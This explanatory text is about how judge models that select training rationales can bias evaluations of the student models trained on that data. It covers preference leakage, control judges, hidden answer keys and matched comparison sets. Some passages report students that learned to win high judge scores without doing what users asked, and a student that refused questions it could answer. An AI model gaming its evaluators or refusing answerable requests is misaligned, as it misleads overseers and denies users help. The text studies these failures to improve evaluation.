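The judge that selected the training data is an unreliable way to test what the student learned. The features it wrongly favoured in the rationales will also raise its scores for the student's answers, so the scores will make those features look like quality. Developers may still be tempted to reuse the judge because its instructions are already written and it is cheap to run.

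In the invented example, suppose a student gets 70% of questions right and hedges 20% of its answers, with the same accuracy in both styles. The judge approves 64.6% of its answers. If a later version hedges 60% of its answers and is no more accurate, the judge approves 69.8%, and the developer sees a five-point improvement. The new version's accuracy could fall to about 60% before its approval rate dropped below the old version's.

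### Preference leakage

Switching to another judge may not help if that judge is related to the writer model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges that overrate a student because it has picked up the habits of a related writer model. This differs from self-preference because the judge is scoring a third model's text. The judge and the writer model can be related in three ways:

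- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers. They used versions of the students without any chat training, so that the students would not already have another model's tendencies. The three models that wrote the answers then acted as judges, comparing students that had the same starting point but were trained on different models' answers. The comparisons used 500 chat requests from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0.

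The *preference leakage score* compares two judges' verdicts on the same pair of students, each trained on one judge's answers. For each student, let r be its win rate with the related judge, u its win rate with the other judge, and m the average of the two. The score is the mean over both students of

(r − m) / m

Suppose each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%. Then m is 50% for both students, and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. In a real case, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% on AlpacaEval, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. Gemini's student won 63.2% of the time when Gemini was the judge and 44.9% when GPT-4o was. The score was 18.4%, close to the 18.3-percentage-point gap between the two judges on each student.

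The table gives the average score on the two benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the researchers added later.

| Pair of writer and judge models | Mistral-7B student | Qwen2.5-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
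| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Every pair that includes Gemini has a clearly positive score, and two of the three pairs with Llama are close to zero. One biased judge is enough to make a pair's score positive, so the score alone can't identify which judge is responsible. To find out, three people compared the students' answers to 100 questions. Measured against their majority verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students the most and Llama favoured its own the least. The size of the effect also depends on the judge's instructions. Rewording the prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% but slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score.

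More distant relationships produced less leakage. The following figures are for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between writer and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student trained on one judge's answers wrote the training data for a second student. The judge favoured the second student almost as strongly as the first. A developer who uses a public dataset therefore needs to know which models' answers were used to train the model that wrote it, and companies often don't disclose this.

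Smaller students generally had higher scores. In the Llama 3 family, the score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion, and in the Qwen3 family it fell from 31.8% at 0.6 billion to 25.6% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as its format. They also mixed the related model's answers with text written by people or by other models. The score rose steadily with the related model's share of the data, and no share was low enough to be clearly safe.

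Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on programming and writing, where more than one answer can be good. It was also weaker when judges gave completeness as their reason than when they gave fairness or responsibility. All these tests used chat answers, but they suggest that for rationales, leakage matters less when a judge checks a calculation than when it rates the student's explanation.

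In one variant, the related model chose between two existing answers instead of writing the training text, and the students learned from its choices through DPO. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the model wrote the answers. Choosing between answers is closer to what a judge does when it selects rationales, and the lower score suggests that selecting passes on fewer visible habits than writing does. But the training method changed too, so the experiment doesn't show what the score would be for SFT on selected text.

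### What causes the leakage and what reduces it

When asked whether a text came from a student model trained on their own output, the judges did about as well as guessing. However, a small classifier trained on the students' answers could tell which of three students had written a text 82.4% of the time, so the writer models had left detectable traces in those answers.

Many of those traces were stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had a similar effect. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%, so some of the preference came from features that the rewriting didn't remove.

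The researchers also tested remedies on human-labelled pairs that included a reply from a model related to GPT-4. They measured *error bias*, which is how often GPT-4 chose the related reply when people preferred the other one, minus how often it made the opposite mistake.

| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Instruction to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
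| One correction for all cases | 20.7 |
| Separate corrections for different contexts | 7.3 |

*Contextual calibration* is the only remedy with a large effect. It estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of similar examples and adjusts the verdicts to correct for it, so a developer needs suitable examples for each kind of question. According to an appendix, GPT-4 wrote the other reply in each pair. If so, these figures would partly measure self-preference.

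### Using an unrelated judge as a control

A simpler precaution is to exclude related judges. *CoEval* (2026) allows no judge from the same company as the student. If the student was trained on another model's rationales, the rule should also exclude judges from the writer model's company, since the leaked habits come from there. Even then, *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) warns that separate judges were probably trained on much of the same internet text and may share its assumptions.

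If a developer can't avoid a related judge, an unrelated one can serve as a control. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues did this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene trainees. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 scenarios with feedback. The researchers fine-tuned two student models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on up to 3,800 of them and tested both on the other 200. Five judges scored the responses from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, including correctness and safety.

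Two of the judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite-4.2-30B, each came from the same family as one student. Gemma-4-31B was related to neither student nor to the training data, so it was the control. For the Qwen judge, the measure of family preference was

(Qwen judge's score for the Qwen student − its score for the Granite student) − (Gemma's score for the Qwen student − its score for the Granite student)

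On safety, the Qwen judge scored the Qwen student 0.024 higher than the Granite student, and the Gemma judge scored it 0.014 higher. The difference of 0.010 may reflect the Qwen judge's preference for the Qwen student. Subtracting one gap from the other removes the effect of a judge being equally strict with both students, and of any difference in quality that both judges score alike.

The researchers used a *bootstrap* to check whether such a difference could be due to chance. They drew responses at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, and then recalculated the difference. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the range covering the middle 95% of the results. For safety, this range was −0.024 to 0.045, which includes zero, so they did not count the difference as bias.

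None of the judges met the criterion for bias. Five of the 14 comparisons with Gemma pointed towards family preference, but all five intervals included zero. In the only comparison whose interval excluded zero, the Qwen judge graded the Qwen student's correctness more harshly than Gemma did, which is the opposite of family preference.

This is weak evidence that the judges were unbiased. With 200 responses per student, the interval for instruction following still included a preference of 0.084 for the Qwen student. No judge scored the students more than 0.036 apart on correctness, so a bias too small to detect could still decide which student looks better. Gemma also gave 84% of responses the top mark for correctness, which left little room for differences to appear.

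The check on the training data was weaker still. Both students were trained only on Claude's text, so the researchers tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores rose relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the number of training examples grew. No criterion showed the expected rise in both students. But the comparison would not detect the bias if 1,000 examples were enough for the students to pick up Claude's habits. A better test would be to train another copy of each student on a different model's text, as in the preference leakage experiment.

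The evaluation still revealed other faults. Thirty-five of the Qwen students' responses ran to the length limit, mostly with repeated or unrelated text. The judges also differed much more in strictness than the students did in quality, with average correctness scores for the same Granite student ranging from 0.730 to 0.950. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable. For 39 responses, GPT-6.1 Sol was the only judge to flag invented facts. No dental expert has graded the responses, so it isn't known whether GPT-6.1 Sol or the other four judges were right.

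### When a stronger judge disagrees

A developer can also have a stronger judge examine the student. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains models with smaller judges and keeps GPT-OSS-120B for the final evaluation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the smaller judges' scores can diverge from the stronger judge's. They trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's 0-to-9 scores, then used reinforcement learning to train students to earn high scores from the small judges. GPT-OSS-120B then scored the students' responses to 1,000 new requests.

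When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, most students eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same students rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The usual validation would not have predicted the fall, since the largest of these judges had an agreement of 0.88 (1 is perfect) with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers.

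Students trained with judges that reasoned first also scored well when GPT-OSS-120B judged them. But when Liu and colleagues read the output of one high-scoring student, they found that it had learned to get high scores from judges without doing what users asked. It scored above several much stronger models on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A falling score from a stronger judge is therefore a useful warning, but a high score doesn't prove that a student is good, so someone has to read a sample of its answers.

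SFT on a finished dataset is less likely to teach a student to please judges, unless the developer repeatedly writes and selects new rationales.

### Hidden answer keys

When questions have known answers, an answer key kept out of training is a better check than any judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy, measured against the key, stayed at about 20%.

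The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the student's error rate, because at worst the judge approves everything. A judge can therefore overrate a weak student much more than a strong one. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. In a test that let the model reason, accuracy was 84% before the training, and the gap was only about 9 percentage points.

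Other judges would not have exposed most of the errors. Even when Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. A similar gap appeared without training when a judge picked the best of several answers, which is how many developers choose rationales. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the student's reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, though this depends on the judge being able to solve the problems.

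### Losses that overall accuracy hides

An overall accuracy figure can be correct and still hide a serious loss in one subject. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used reinforcement learning to train students to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A student earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a rejected answer. One strict judge accepted an answer only if it rated the answer at least about 98% likely to be correct. In the 750-question training set, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 questions about capitals of former states, but this judge rejected 11 of those answers.

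On questions outside the training set, the trained student refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before training. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training had not erased this knowledge.

To isolate the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's rejections and changed only the 12 verdicts on former capitals. The student refused 5% of questions about other former capitals when all 12 verdicts were acceptances and 90% when all were rejections. They also trained students with an answer key plus random rejections, adjusted so that these students said "I don't know" as often as the judges' students did. Across all subjects, the two groups refused nearly the same number of questions they could have answered, 26.6 and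 25.5 per 100. The difference between the groups appeared only when these refusals were counted separately for each subject.

These students earned points for declining to answer, whereas students trained by SFT on rationales that all answer the question do not. If a judge rejects most rationales on one topic, a student could still get little practice in that topic, so a developer should test the student separately on each topic where the judge rejected an unusually large share of the rationales.

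### A comparison that isolates the judge's effect

To measure how a judge's selections affected a student, the developer needs comparison students that differ only in how their training data was selected. Each selection comes from the same pool of rationales, and the developer trains a copy of the same starting model on each one with the same settings. *DeGMatch* (2026) compares data-selection methods in this way. It includes a random selection and a selection of the longest traces. Comparing a judge's selection with the longest traces would also show whether the judge had done more than pick long texts.

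Suppose the developer draws 2,000 rationales from the invented pool, with the same proportions of styles and errors as the pool, and has experts read all of them. At ten minutes each, this takes about 333 hours. The developer then makes five training sets of 1,200 rationales each. The table assumes that the experts make no mistakes.

| Selection | Share correct | Share hedged | What comparing it with the judge's set measures |
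|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 88.9% | 23.2% | |
| A second, unrelated judge | Varies | Varies | Whether the choice of judge matters |
| Experts | 100% | 20% | The combined cost of the judge's errors and preferences |
| Random | 70% | 20% | Whether the judge's selection helps at all |
| Random, matched for accuracy | 88.9% | 20% | The effect of the judge's preferences |

For the matched set, the developer uses the experts' labels to draw 1,066 correct rationales and 134 wrong ones at random. This set contains as many errors as the judge's set, but the judge didn't select its rationales. Without it, the developer can't tell whether a student did worse because of the judge's preferences or just because of the number of errors the judge let through.

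If the judge prefers long rationales, its student will train on more text even when the sets being compared have equal numbers of rationales, so the developer should also compare sets with equal numbers of tokens. Results can also depend on the size of the training set. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, the student's performance rose, fell and rose again as the set grew. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) deals with this by comparing each method with random selection at six sizes, from 1% to 75% of the data.

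The students then need separate tests of accuracy, style and refusals, because a single quality score would mix them together:

- *Accuracy*: a hidden answer key checks the final answers, and experts who don't know which student wrote a rationale check its steps.
- *Style*: the developer counts hedges, length and formatting in answers to the same questions. A classifier can also try to tell the students apart, which may reveal differences that nobody thought to count.
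- *Refusals*: the developer counts refusals by topic on questions that the starting model answered correctly, and includes harmful requests that the student should refuse.

(Hidden traits need the separate methods described in the previous section.)

The differences may be small, since the judge's set in this example has only about 39 more hedged rationales than the matched set. If each student's share of hedged answers exactly matched the share in its training set, the developer would need about 2,600 answers from each student to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even with that many answers, chance differences between training runs could hide the effect, so the developer should train several students on each set. The effect would be easier to detect if the judge picked the best of several candidates for each question.

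The original judge can also score the students, as long as the developer uses those scores only to measure the judge's bias. If the judge scores the student trained on its labels 8 points above the student trained on the matched set, and experts put the difference at 1 point, the judge has overstated the difference by 7 points.
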